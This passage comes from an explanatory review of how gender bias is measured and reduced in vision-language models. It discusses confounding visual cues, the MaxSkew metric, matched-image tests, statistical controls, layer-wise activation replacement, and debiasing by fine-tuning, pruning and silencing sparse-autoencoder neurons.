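A test can also keep the activity the same and change how it is presented to the model. Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Symphony of Bias*, where the activity was playing one of 22 musical instruments. The text version named the instrument, as in "a person is playing the harp". The picture version showed the instrument without a player, and the sound version played a short sequence of random notes. The expected gender for each instrument came from earlier research and a survey of 47 people.

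The models rated how likely the player was to be male, female or non-binary, from very low (1) to very high (5). The researchers subtracted the rating for the unexpected gender from the rating for the expected one and divided the difference by the sum of all three ratings, so a positive score matches the stereotype. For a harpist, where the expected gender is female, ratings of 4 for female, 3 for male and 2 for non-binary give a score of (4 − 3)/9 ≈ 0.11.

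Five of the ten models received only text. The other five took each instrument both as text and in one other form, so their results give the fairest comparison. These are the averages across instruments:

| Model | Text | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.132 | 0.065 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.041 | 0.058 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.034 | 0.040 | – |
| Music Flamingo | 0.129 | – | 0.052 |
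| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 0.086 | – | 0.00 |

Farsi and colleagues conclude that the match with stereotypes is strongest in text, weaker in pictures and weakest in sound. However, the average score for pictures is lower than for text only because of LLaVA-NeXT. The other two VLMs scored slightly higher with pictures. The share of scores that were zero or positive gives the ranking more support. Across the three VLMs, it was about 94% for text and 79% for pictures.

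Qwen2-Audio probably scored zero in the sound test because it couldn't recognize most of the instruments. It correctly identified fewer than 10% of them from their sound. Music Flamingo identified 71%, and its answers matched the stereotype for 15 of the 21 instruments in the same test. A low score in a picture or sound test can therefore come from poor recognition of the activity as well as from a weak gender association.

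### Changes to the activity and changes to the question

"A chef" and "a person cooking in the kitchen" describe different activities, done by different groups of people. A well-informed, unbiased person could give different gender shares for them, so the reversal doesn't mean the measurement is unreliable. The same is true of "teacher" and "professor", for which the Stable Diffusion models and Emu also tended to draw different genders. A researcher measuring an association with cooking has to say which kind of cooking the test covers.

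Other changes, such as adding a "cannot tell" option, reordering the options, translating a prompt accurately or changing the people in the examples, don't alter the activity, who does it or who is in the picture. Nor does replacing "the man" with "the person on the right" when the picture makes both people's gender clear. If a model's apparent gender bias shifts after any of these changes, the measurement depends on how the question is asked. MiniCPM's swing of almost 55 percentage points is the clearest case here, and GPT-5's change of direction between REFLECT's tasks on education is another.

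The scripts about cooks don't clearly belong to either group. The direct prompt and the script prompt may refer to different kinds of cooking, and the tasks also differ, since the first is about what is typical and the second requires a single character. For clearly domestic activities such as grocery shopping, only the task differs, yet the models still went from a strong lean towards women in their direct answers to an even split in their scripts. Their answers to a direct question about who does the shopping would therefore poorly predict whom they put in a story about it.

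## Telling a gender stereotype from a reaction to other visual cues

A model may treat photographs of men and women differently because of a confounding cue, a visual feature other than gender that differs between the two sets of photographs and affects the model's answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher shows a model photographs of men and women and asks whether each person is a programmer. A computer is visible in 70% of the men's photographs and 30% of the women's. The model says "programmer" for 80% of the photographs with a computer and 20% of those without one, whatever the person's gender. It therefore says "programmer" for

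men: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

women: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

The selection gap is 24 percentage points, yet the model would answer in the same way if the men and women changed places. This is an indirect effect of gender, because it runs through the computer. Its size is the difference in how often the cue appears, multiplied by the cue's effect on the answer:

(0.7 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24

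Now suppose the model is also 10 points more likely to say "programmer" for a man, whether or not the image shows a computer. The men's rate rises to 72% and the raw gap to 34 points. Matched images show each scene once with a man and once with a woman, so computers are equally common for both, and the remaining 10-point gap is the direct effect. A researcher who used only the ordinary photographs and attributed the whole gap to a stereotype would overstate the stereotype's effect more than threefold.

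A confounding cue can also hide a stereotype. If computers appeared in 30% of the men's photographs and 70% of the women's, the same model would label 48% of the men and 62% of the women as programmers. This would look like a 14-point bias towards women, even though the model still labels men as programmers 10 points more often than women when the scene is the same.

The direct effect may also depend on the scene. For example, a model might favour men by 10 points when a computer is visible and not at all otherwise. Matched images made only from office photographs would then show a 10-point gap, while those made only from beach photographs would show none.

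An indirect effect isn't always a fault. A computer is reasonable evidence that someone programs, so an image search for "programmer" should rank people using one higher. But the women in the example still appear less often in the results. The direct effect shows whether the model reacts to gender, while the raw gap shows how results differ between the men and women in these photographs.

### How well the surroundings predict gender

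One might hope to remove the problem by finding the few objects that differ and balancing them. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, showed why this is so difficult. They took photographs from two large collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages, removed different parts of them, and trained classifiers to predict the person's labelled gender from what was left. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier gives a higher "female" score to a randomly chosen picture of a woman than to one of a man, so guessing gives 50%. These are some of the results for MS-COCO:

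| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The picture with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The picture with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Only the average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

Three numbers for the average colour were enough to do better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin. Women also filled more of the picture, 18% on average compared with 13% for men.

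The objects most useful for predicting "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those for "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. But a classifier given only ten of the 80 kinds of object, chosen at random, still reached 58.0%. Balancing the skateboards and handbags would therefore leave many weaker cues. Meister and colleagues also examined a method that removes gender information from pictures, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it deleted lay outside the person. Much of what it deleted could be useful for recognising objects or activities.

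They don't claim that other models use these cues. A classifier trained to predict gender will use any difference that helps, whereas a VLM answering a question about cooking may ignore the colour of the grass. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined whether other models use such cues in four collections used to measure gender bias. They first checked that the cues were present, using equal numbers of men and women and excluding photographs of several people. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that each received one kind of information, where guessing would give 50%.

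| Collection | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

The list of objects was 8 to 15 points better at predicting gender than the picture of the background. One reason could be that the background pictures had the person's region blacked out, which also hid anything the person was wearing or holding. The list could still include these items, such as ties and handbags. It also came from Detic, the object detector that recognises neckties better in pictures of men. Some of the 71% to 81% may therefore reflect how people dress, or the detector's uneven accuracy, rather than the scene around them.

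### What MaxSkew measures

For contrastive encoders, Hirota and colleagues measured bias with a score for search results called MaxSkew. The encoder ranks a gender-balanced set of photographs by their similarity to a neutral query, such as "A photo of a doctor". For the first k results, the score is

MaxSkew@k = ln (share of the more common gender / 0.5)

If 15 of the first 25 results show men, the score is ln (0.60 / 0.50) = 0.18. An even split gives 0, and results that all show one gender give 0.69. The score is never negative, so if an encoder returns men for "engineer" and women for "nurse", the two scores don't cancel out in the average.

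A search can have a high MaxSkew without any notion of gender, as Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, demonstrated. They took captions from MS-COCO, replaced words such as "man" with "person", and ranked the captions by the words they shared with the query, giving rare words more weight. This simple word count had a MaxSkew@25 of 0.29. CLIP scored 0.28 on the same photographs, and a random ranking scored 0.15. (The random score isn't zero because 25 results rarely split evenly. On average the larger group has about 58% of them, and ln (0.58 / 0.50) is 0.15.)

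The word count scored so high because men and women do different things in this collection. Men are over-represented in the sports scenes, and women in kitchens and bathrooms. A search for a person skateboarding correctly returns mostly men if most of the skateboarders are men. When the set had equal numbers of men and women overall, the word count still scored 0.25 and CLIP 0.24. A MaxSkew of 0.24 on these photographs is therefore no evidence that CLIP has gender associations, although it may still have them, since two searches can reach the same score for different reasons.

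### Small edits and large changes in bias scores

Hirota and colleagues then edited the photographs and measured the bias again. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. If M is the bias score on the original photographs and M′ the score on the edited ones, the sensitivity is

Δ = 100 × |M − M′| / |M|

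They tested five contrastive encoders and six generative VLMs, using the questions about traits, skills and jobs from the earlier study of 22 open VLMs. They scored the encoders with MaxSkew@1000 and the generative VLMs by the gap in yes-rate between men and women.

The weakest background blur changed the gap of one generative model, mPLUG-Owl3, by 175% and the MaxSkew of one version of CLIP by 43%. Stronger blurring produced changes of up to 203% and 51%. Blacking out only 10% of the objects changed the scores of LLaVA-OneVision by 20% on average and those of the smallest CLIP by 17%. Changes in brightness mostly had little effect. In general, editing a cue changed the score more when the cue was a better predictor of gender, with a correlation of 0.31 for the generative models and 0.54 for the encoders.

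Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often measure reactions to such cues instead of gender bias. Their results are a good reason to distrust small differences between models on ordinary photographs, but their stronger conclusion about the benchmarks has several problems.

The percentages are large partly because the initial gaps were small. The 175% for mPLUG-Owl3 is a change from −0.92 to −2.53 percentage points, where a negative gap means more "yes" answers for women. Qwen2-VL's gap on PHASE grew by 1.1 points, from 3.82 to 4.92, which is an increase of only 29%. Hirota and colleagues excluded initial gaps below half a point, but a gap just above that limit can still double with a change of about half a point.

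A tiny first score may also hide larger biases, because a model that favours women on some questions and men on others can average close to zero over all 81. Small differences in score can also change the rankings considerably. When objects were blacked out, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased, but its gap rose only from 0.65 to about 1.1 points, and two other models had started within 0.07 points of it.

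However, the changes are too consistent to be just noise. LLaVA-OneVision's gap on COCO-gender was −1.13 points on the original photographs and −3.01, −3.22 and −3.12 points at the three levels of blur.

Blurring a kitchen may also hide the signs that someone is cooking. If the stove disappears and a model changes its answer about whether the person would make a good cook, the model has lost evidence it could reasonably use. Hirota and colleagues had people check samples of the edited pictures, and these checkers identified the original gender at least 99.5% of the time. But the researchers didn't ask them whether they could still tell what the person was doing.

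Weak blurring of the background raised MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of encoder and collection. If the background had been the main source of the skew, blurring it should have lowered the score. More likely, the encoders relied more on the person once the background gave less information, which suggests that they reacted to the person's appearance, including clothing. Blacking out 10% of the objects lowered MaxSkew in all 20 combinations, so objects probably account for part of the skew. This isn't certain, because the black patches sometimes covered part of a face and could make pictures harder to match with any query.

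A large sensitivity therefore can't show that a model is free of stereotypes. In the invented example, removing every computer would reduce the gap from 34 points to 10, a sensitivity of 71%, but leave the direct effect unchanged. An edit can even create a gap where no confounding cue exists. Suppose a model answers yes for half of the men and half of the women when the scene is clear, but for 60% of the men and 40% of the women when it is blurred. The score rises from 0 to 20 points because the model relies on gender when it has little other information, even if the men and women had exactly the same backgrounds. Hirota and colleagues exclude this case in their mathematical argument by assuming that an edit leaves the overall mix of backgrounds unchanged, but blurring all the backgrounds clearly changes that mix.

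The results of Hirota and colleagues also do not carry over directly to every earlier test. They used full photographs because these are closer to the images models receive in practice, whereas the study of 22 open VLMs cropped each photograph to the person, which removed most of the background. The generative models Hirota and colleagues tested had no more than 8 billion parameters.

They recommend reporting a model's sensitivity alongside its bias score, and suggest combining the two:

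β = bias × (1 + αΔ)

α sets how much instability counts toward the score. In the paper's example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. The formula ranks them this way only if α is greater than 2. At α = 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still looks better. Reporting the gap before and after each edit, in percentage points, would avoid both the choice of α and the inflated percentages.

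### Suits, offices and beauty filters

Suits and offices are more common in real photographs than blurred backgrounds and black patches. Cherep and colleagues studied edits of this more natural kind, and one of their tasks was choosing between job candidates. An image-editing model altered 100 artificial pictures of people to make each person look more employable. In longer versions of the procedure, it edited each picture repeatedly, using another model's feedback. Nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between the versions. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and set aside choices that changed with the order.

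Across all four tasks, a single round of editing raised a model's chance of choosing a picture by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. With the method that worked best overall, GPT-5.2 chose the original in 33% of its comparisons and the final version in 67%. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 22% and 73%. These percentages combine candidates with products, houses and hotels. The edits also swayed people, who chose the original 19% of the time and the final version 72% when they compared the candidates.

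The successful edits to candidates tended to replace casual clothes with suits, blazers and ties, move the person into an office, crop the picture to the head and shoulders or waist, and add a smile. When Cherep and colleagues directly instructed the editing model to make these changes, the resulting pictures did slightly better than those from the long procedure. This is good evidence that the changes together caused the preference.

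The study didn't compare men with women, but it shows how large an indirect effect could be. If a suit and an office raised a candidate's chances by 30 percentage points, and appeared in men's photographs 20 percentage points more often than in women's, men would gain 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points, even if the model had no direct preference for men. But even the best matched pictures might no longer show the same person. Two human raters tried to pair each original with its final version, and both failed for 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed candidates.

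Cherep and colleagues also tried to remove the advantage by visual normalisation, in which an editing model evens out irrelevant features of the two pictures, such as lighting and setting, before the choice. Three rounds worked better than one, but the VLMs still reacted to the original edits. Their choices also changed more often with the order of the pictures, as one would expect if the two had become harder to tell apart. The published regression implies that, when human judges compared candidates, three rounds reduced the share choosing the edited picture from about 83% to 58%.

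Normalisation could make a comparison between a man and a woman fairer in the same way. But it changes both pictures, including the one that nobody had improved. An editing model asked to make two people look equally professional might also change how masculine or feminine they look.

Faces can differ in ways that matter even when everything around them is the same. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested seven open VLMs on portraits of 462 people, all with the same clothes, neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. Each portrait also had a version made with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The models answered 91 forced-choice questions, such as whether the person was confident or insecure.

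The filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions on average, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 86.2%). For the 33 questions that contrasted a good trait with a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and the change nearly always favoured the filtered face. So if one group of portraits is more attractive than the other, attractiveness rather than gender may explain a difference in the answers.

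Gender had an even more consistent effect on jobs. The models chose between 19 pairs of jobs, such as doctor and nurse, and their answers differed significantly between men and women for 93.2% of the pairs on average. Every significant difference followed the stereotype. Clothing and background can't explain this, because they didn't vary. This is the strongest evidence here that open models react to the person and not just to the surroundings. However, the men and women were different people, so they could also have differed in hair or attractiveness.

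The two effects interacted, and in five of the seven models, gender differences across the 91 questions were stronger with the filter. The filter may make women look more feminine, which would affect the strength of the gender cue as well as attractiveness. Gulati and colleagues count significant results, so their 93.2% figure measures how widespread the effect is. It doesn't measure the effect's size, because with 924 portraits even a small difference can be significant.

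### What matched images solve and leave open

If a model sees the same scene once with a man and once with a woman, the desk, the lighting and anything else that stays the same can't explain a difference in its decisions. Decisions can still differ by gender, as they did on the FOCUS images, in which Chen and colleagues changed little more than the face.

Smith and colleagues applied the idea to MS-COCO by using an image-editing model to make two versions of each photograph, one with a man and one with a woman, while keeping the background unchanged. CLIP's MaxSkew@25 was 0.27 on the original photographs and 0.23 on the edited ones, where the differences between encoders nearly disappeared. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the measured bias comes from the background.

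Every scene was in the edited collection twice, once with a man and once with a woman. An encoder whose rankings did not depend on the person would place the two versions next to each other, so the first 25 results would contain 12 images of one gender and 13 of the other. That gives a MaxSkew of ln(0.52 / 0.50), or 0.04. CLIP's MaxSkew of 0.23 is far higher, so its rankings must have depended on something that differed between the two versions.

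The two versions differed in more than gender. When asked to make someone "more feminine", the editing model could overdo pink clothes, and when asked for "more masculine", it could add an exaggerated beard. Marin-Llobet and colleagues' test with pink scrubs showed that the colour of clothing alone can change a VLM's internal gender score. An editing model trained on stereotyped pictures of women can therefore introduce the stereotype into the test, as can an image generator that creates both versions from scratch.

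Smith and colleagues needed an automatic filter to remove bad edits from their matched images, and only 3,973 of 11,541 photographs passed it for both genders. Simple scenes were more likely to pass, so the test provides less evidence about crowded or cluttered pictures, where models have the most difficulty working out who is doing what.

Chen and colleagues edited only the face, which avoids most changes in clothing, but hair, necklines, expression and apparent age can still change.

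A VLM has access to a person's gender only through visible features such as the face, hair, body shape and clothes. Meister and colleagues' classifier predicted gender much better than chance even from a white silhouette. If a researcher holds all the visible features constant, the "man" and the "woman" are the same picture. Even with better editing software, the researcher therefore has to decide which features count as part of perceived gender and which should stay the same. A direct effect of gender in an image is the effect of the features counted as gender.

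A computer in an image is clearly not a gender cue and a face is, but long hair and skirts are harder to classify. If a model rates candidates in skirts as less suited to engineering, a test that puts everyone in trousers would show no bias, yet nearly all the people who lose out in practice would be women. It makes more sense to let clothes vary with gender, as they typically do, when studying discrimination, and to keep them the same when testing whether the model reacts to faces. Reporting both results is more informative than reporting either one alone.

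### Controls for a sound test

Matched images control for the scene, but the form of the question can still produce a false result. When a model chooses between two people, each pair has to appear in both orders because models may favour the first candidate, as they did in Rozado's hiring test. Researchers usually then keep only the pairs in which the model chose the same person twice, which can exaggerate a preference. For example, a model might always choose the man in 10% of pairs and the first picture in the other 90%. It would choose the man 55% of the time over both orders, but 100% of the time after the researcher discarded the inconsistent pairs. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their comparisons, mostly because a model had refused to answer, so the distortion there was probably limited. Reporting the share of discarded pairs and the average over both orders lets readers see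 how much the filtering changed the result.

The same question should also appear in several wordings and with its options in different orders. Gulati and colleagues averaged results over four versions of each question, which varied the order of the two answers and the order of the letters in the instruction but kept the rest of the wording fixed. A fuller test would also compare "Is this person a programmer?" with "Does this person write software for a living?" and report how much the gap varies. If the gap changes sign between two wordings with the same meaning, it is poor evidence of a stereotype in either direction.

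Pictures without the person measure the indirect effect, which is the part of the gap that comes from other visual cues. In the invented example, a researcher could remove everyone from the photographs and ask whether a programmer works at each desk. If the model reacted to the computers as before, it would answer yes for 62% of the scenes that had contained men and 38% of those that had contained women. Adding this 24-point gap to the 10 points from the matched images gives the raw gap of 34. If the two parts don't add up to the raw gap, the model's reaction to gender probably depends on the scene, or removing the people has changed something else.

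Covering the person with a black shape isn't enough for this control, because the shape itself carries information about gender. Meister and colleagues' classifier did better with a mask in the person's exact outline than with a rectangle, and the rectangle's position and size alone still gave an AUC of 58.0%. Filling in the area with a plausible background, or photographing the same scene with nobody in it, is better.

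The last control concerns the margin of error. Gulati and colleagues' models answered 7,063,056 prompts involving only 462 people. Asking again about the same face shows more precisely how a model treats that face, but adds no information about other faces. Similarly, the FOCUS images come from only 48 photographs, so Chen and colleagues resampled whole photographs, each with all its versions, to check how stable their multiple-choice results were.

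Activities vary too. A model may favour men strongly for programming and slightly for gardening, and a study of six activities has only six chances to find out how much this matters. If σ_A is the standard deviation of the true gap between activities, σ_P the standard deviation between matched pairs of photographs within an activity, A the number of activities and n the number of pairs for each, the standard error of the average gap is

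√(σ_A² / A + σ_P² / (A × n))

With invented values of 10 points for σ_A and 20 points for σ_P, this gives the following approximate 95% intervals:

| Design | Matched pairs | Interval around the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 activities, 8 pairs each | 48 | ± 9.8 points |
| 6 activities, 80 pairs each | 480 | ± 8.2 points |
| 48 activities, 1 pair each | 48 | ± 6.3 points |

Using ten times as many photographs of the same six activities barely narrows the interval, while spreading the original 48 pairs over 48 activities narrows it by more than a third. A researcher who treated the 48 pairs in the first design as independent would report ± 6.3 points instead of the correct ± 9.8. These comparisons apply to claims about activities in general. For a claim about cooking alone, variation between activities doesn't matter, and the researcher needs photographs of many different kitchens and cooks.

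## Where the association acts inside the model and what reduces it

A sound test can show that a model's answer depends on gender, but not which part of the model is responsible. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that better remedies depend on knowing this. They expect that the language model, the vision encoder and their joint training all contribute.

To find the part of the model responsible for the association, researchers change a signal inside the model and check whether the answer changes. One method, activation replacement, uses two inputs, such as pictures of the same kitchen with a man in one and a woman in the other. The researcher runs the model on the man's picture and saves one layer's activations, the vectors that the layer computes. They then run the model on the woman's picture, replacing that layer's activations with the saved ones.

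Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is this person a good cook?" with a probability of 0.50 for the man and 0.70 for the woman. If replacing the activations at one layer lowers the probability for the woman to 0.55, the replacement removes 0.15 of the 0.20 difference, or 75%. The percentages for different layers don't add up to 100%, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. For the same reason, a large effect at one layer shows that the gender signal passes through it, but not that the signal began there.

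### More bias from the picture than from the words

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, made an early attempt to trace gender bias through a VLM. They used GLIP, which finds objects in a photograph when given a list of object names. Their measure compares how often GLIP detects an object that isn't there (the false positive rate, or FPR) in pictures of men and of women, and adds up the differences over all objects:

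bias = Σ |FPR for men − FPR for women|

Comparing MS-COCO photographs of men and women gave a score of 1.43. When Weng and colleagues instead compared two random halves of the men's photographs, the score was only 0.28, so chance explains little of the difference between men and women. GLIP tended to falsely detect indoor objects in photographs of women and vehicles in photographs of men.

Masking the person in the picture lowered the bias score by 33%, while replacing gender words in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%. On a second dataset, the reductions were 13% and 6%. Changing both inputs lowered the score more than changing either one alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Weng and colleagues conclude that image features contribute most to the bias.

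The comparison favours that conclusion because the text was only a list of names such as "teddy bear" and "handbag". Weng and colleagues acknowledge that text this simple probably had a smaller effect. Two-thirds of the score also remained when the person was masked. Much of that may come from the surroundings, for example if GLIP falsely detects ovens in kitchens and kitchens appear more often in the pictures of women.

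One tested remedy swaps the gender of faces in the image. A face detector finds each face, a classifier predicts its gender, and the program pastes in a stock face of the other gender. GLIP then uses the average of the image features from the original and edited versions. This lowered the bias score by 22%, while GLIP's average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. A similar averaging of gender words in the text lowered the bias by 8% without reducing precision.

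### Activation replacement in eight generative VLMs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined generative VLMs layer by layer in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. (They are not the team behind *Men Also Like Shopping*.) They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, along with MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. Each model received 500 samples from FACET, a set of photographs labelled by occupation, and 500 from MS-COCO.

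The picture stayed the same and only the question changed. For a photograph of a male doctor, the model first had to say whether there was a male doctor in the photo, then whether there was a female doctor. The total effect is the change in the "yes" answer when the gender word becomes wrong. During the run with the wrong word, the researchers replaced one layer's activations with a mixture:

0.4 × activations for the correct word + 0.6 × activations for the wrong word

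The table shows how much of the total effect this undid. A share above 100% means that the replacement more than reversed the change.

| Model | FACET, last language layer | FACET, vision layers | MS-COCO, last language layer | MS-COCO, vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65% | 34–35% | 28% | 23–24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 111% | 78–79% | 87% | 63–64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 96% | 44% | 60% | 48% |
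| InstructBLIP-7B | 50% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 37% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

In the other three models, the last language layer accounted for 14% to 30% on FACET. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the answers are most sensitive to changes in the language layers and that the pattern differs between model families.

The total effect does not measure stereotyping. If the photograph shows a male doctor, a model should answer yes to "male doctor" and no to "female doctor", so a perfectly accurate and unbiased model would have the largest possible effect. The experiment mostly shows where the models compare the gender word with the picture. Finding a stereotype would require checking whether the effect differs between, say, male and female nurses.

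The results for the vision layers are also hard to explain. LLaVA's vision encoder processes the picture without the question, so its activations should be identical in both runs and replacing them should change nothing. Yet LLaVA's figures range from 23% to 79%, while InstructBLIP's are zero, as expected. This unexplained effect may also inflate the figures for the language layers. The rise within the language model, from 33% at the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B to 65% at the last, is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

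The pattern also depended on the question. When the prompt left out the occupation, InstructBLIP's vision layers had a larger effect than its language layers.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the most sensitive layers were also the best places to intervene. They weakened part of the weights in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one layer at a time. Weakening the layer with the second-largest sensitivity changed the bias score by 0.003, while weakening vision layers with low sensitivity changed it by 0.160 to 0.183. The correlation between sensitivity and change was 0.33, which means little with only six layers.

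It is unclear whether the bias fell. Zhao and colleagues calculate the change as the score afterwards minus the score before, yet label positive numbers as reductions. They also warn that weakening the vision layers may simply have damaged the model's ability to interpret pictures.

### Do the findings on location conflict?

Another way to compare the two sides of a model is to retrain one and leave the other unchanged. Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Freeze and Reveal*, using photographs of celebrities whose features, such as beards and smiles, went against gender stereotypes. They then measured the gap between each model's accuracy for men and for women on VISOGENDER's pronoun test. On pictures of two people, retraining CLIP's image encoder reduced the gap from 30 to 8 percentage points, while retraining its text encoder reduced it to 17. In PaliGemma 2, a generative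 VLM, retraining the language side reduced the gap from 45 to 7 points, while retraining the vision side reduced it to 18.

PaliGemma 2's language side has five times as many parameters as its vision side, so retraining the language side can change more. Retraining the vision side also lowered accuracy on pictures of one person from 63% to 40%, so the gap between genders was smaller partly because the model did badly on both.

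The studies that seem to disagree mostly examined different models and decisions:

| Study | Model | Decision | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Contrastive encoders | Which caption about an activity fits | Text encoder |
| Weng and colleagues | GLIP | Which objects are present | Image |
| Kavuri and colleagues | CLIP | Which pronoun fits | Image encoder |
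| Kavuri and colleagues | PaliGemma 2 | Which pronoun fits | Language side |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Small generative VLMs | What gender a hidden person is | Visual pathway |
| Zhao and colleagues | Generative VLMs | Whether a man or woman with a given job is present | Late language layers |

The last two findings are compatible. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed Qwen2-VL's answers by altering visual tokens at layer 16, which is part of the language model. An association can therefore come from the image and still affect the answer in the language layers.

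Xiao and colleagues found that, in six of eight generative VLMs, changing the gender of the person in the picture had a larger average effect than changing the gender word. This shows which input had more influence, but not which component was responsible, because the language model processes both inputs.

The results for CLIP come closest to a real conflict, since Abdollahi and colleagues blame the text encoder and Kavuri and colleagues the image encoder. But the evidence that the text encoder is responsible was weak for several versions of CLIP, and choosing a pronoun is a different task from matching an activity to a caption. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conflicts in research on why VLMs rely more on words than on visual evidence, and attributes these conflicts to the difficulty of tracing how a bias spreads through a model.

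### Fine-tuning, pruning and prompting

A remedy can work without an exact location. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the study of 22 open VLMs, compared five remedies on five of its models. Four of them used this quantity, which is zero when "yes" and "no" each have a probability of one half:

|P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the language model's layers to make the quantity smaller.
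- LoRA fine-tuning leaves those weights alone and trains small matrices added to them.
- Prompt tuning trains 20 vectors that the program inserts at the start of every prompt.
- Pruning removes parts of the language model that matter a lot for the bias but little for general performance.
- Prompt engineering adds an instruction not to judge people by their gender or other physical characteristics, and needs no training.

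The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, with new wordings. The table shows the share of test items with a significant difference between men and women, averaged over the five models. It also shows the change in scores on two general benchmarks of image understanding.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
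| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

Prompt tuning removed the most bias but ruined the models for other uses. The researchers recommend fine-tuning, with LoRA as the more cautious option. It almost eliminated the significant differences for skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models, both kinds of fine-tuning made the bias worse.

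The training target is odd because the right answer to these questions is "unsure", but the target gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each, which leaves none for "unsure". The researchers chose it because models often gave "unsure" little probability already. In their examples, fine-tuning made the probabilities of all three options more equal. This narrows the gap between men and women but doesn't teach a model to recognise that a picture lacks the answer.

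### Silencing "social neurons"

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DebiasLens, a method intended to remove only the gender signal. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from the list. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron and hope that it stands for one recognisable feature.

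An and colleagues trained autoencoders on face photographs and image captions without gender labels. They then used labels to find neurons that were active for at least 90% of the examples of one gender but not for the other. They set the strongest such neuron for each gender to zero and mixed the reconstruction with the original embedding:

new embedding = 0.6 × reconstruction + 0.4 × original

For CLIP, they searched a gender-balanced set of faces with neutral prompts, including 33 about activities, and measured MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results. These are the scores multiplied by 100:

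| CLIP version and prompts | Unchanged | Image encoder altered | Text encoder altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, activities | 19.8 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| ViT-B/16, occupations | 33.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |
| ViT-L/14, activities | 23.2 | 17.2 | 26.9 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L/14, occupations | 31.5 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 25.1 |

When the score falls from 19.8 to 14.2, the more common gender's share of the results drops from about 61% to 58%. Which encoder was better to alter depended on the version of CLIP, and altering the other one left the skew for activities unchanged or made it worse. Two methods that don't identify neurons, Bend-VLM and SANER, did better on activities in ViT-B/16, with scores of 9.8 and 7.7.

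In the image encoder of ViT-B/16, the choice of neurons to silence may matter little. Silencing the gender neurons gave a score of 13.9 and silencing random ones gave 14.1, compared with about 19 to 22 for the unchanged model. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from replacing part of the embedding with a reconstruction. An and colleagues found the text encoder's gender neurons more specific to gender, since silencing them hardly affected age or race bias.

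On an easy test with ten kinds of object, CLIP's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 97.5% with the altered image encoder and from 99.1% to 98.5% with the altered text encoder. Using the reconstruction alone reduced the image encoder's skew further but lowered its accuracy to 59.1%.

An and colleagues altered the image encoder in generative VLMs. In InternVL2-8B, the share of traits, skills and occupations with a significant gender difference fell by 40% to 50%, but the model's score on the reasoning part of MME also fell by 11%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of occupations with such a difference fell only from 35% to 32.5%.

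### Adjusting the last ten layers

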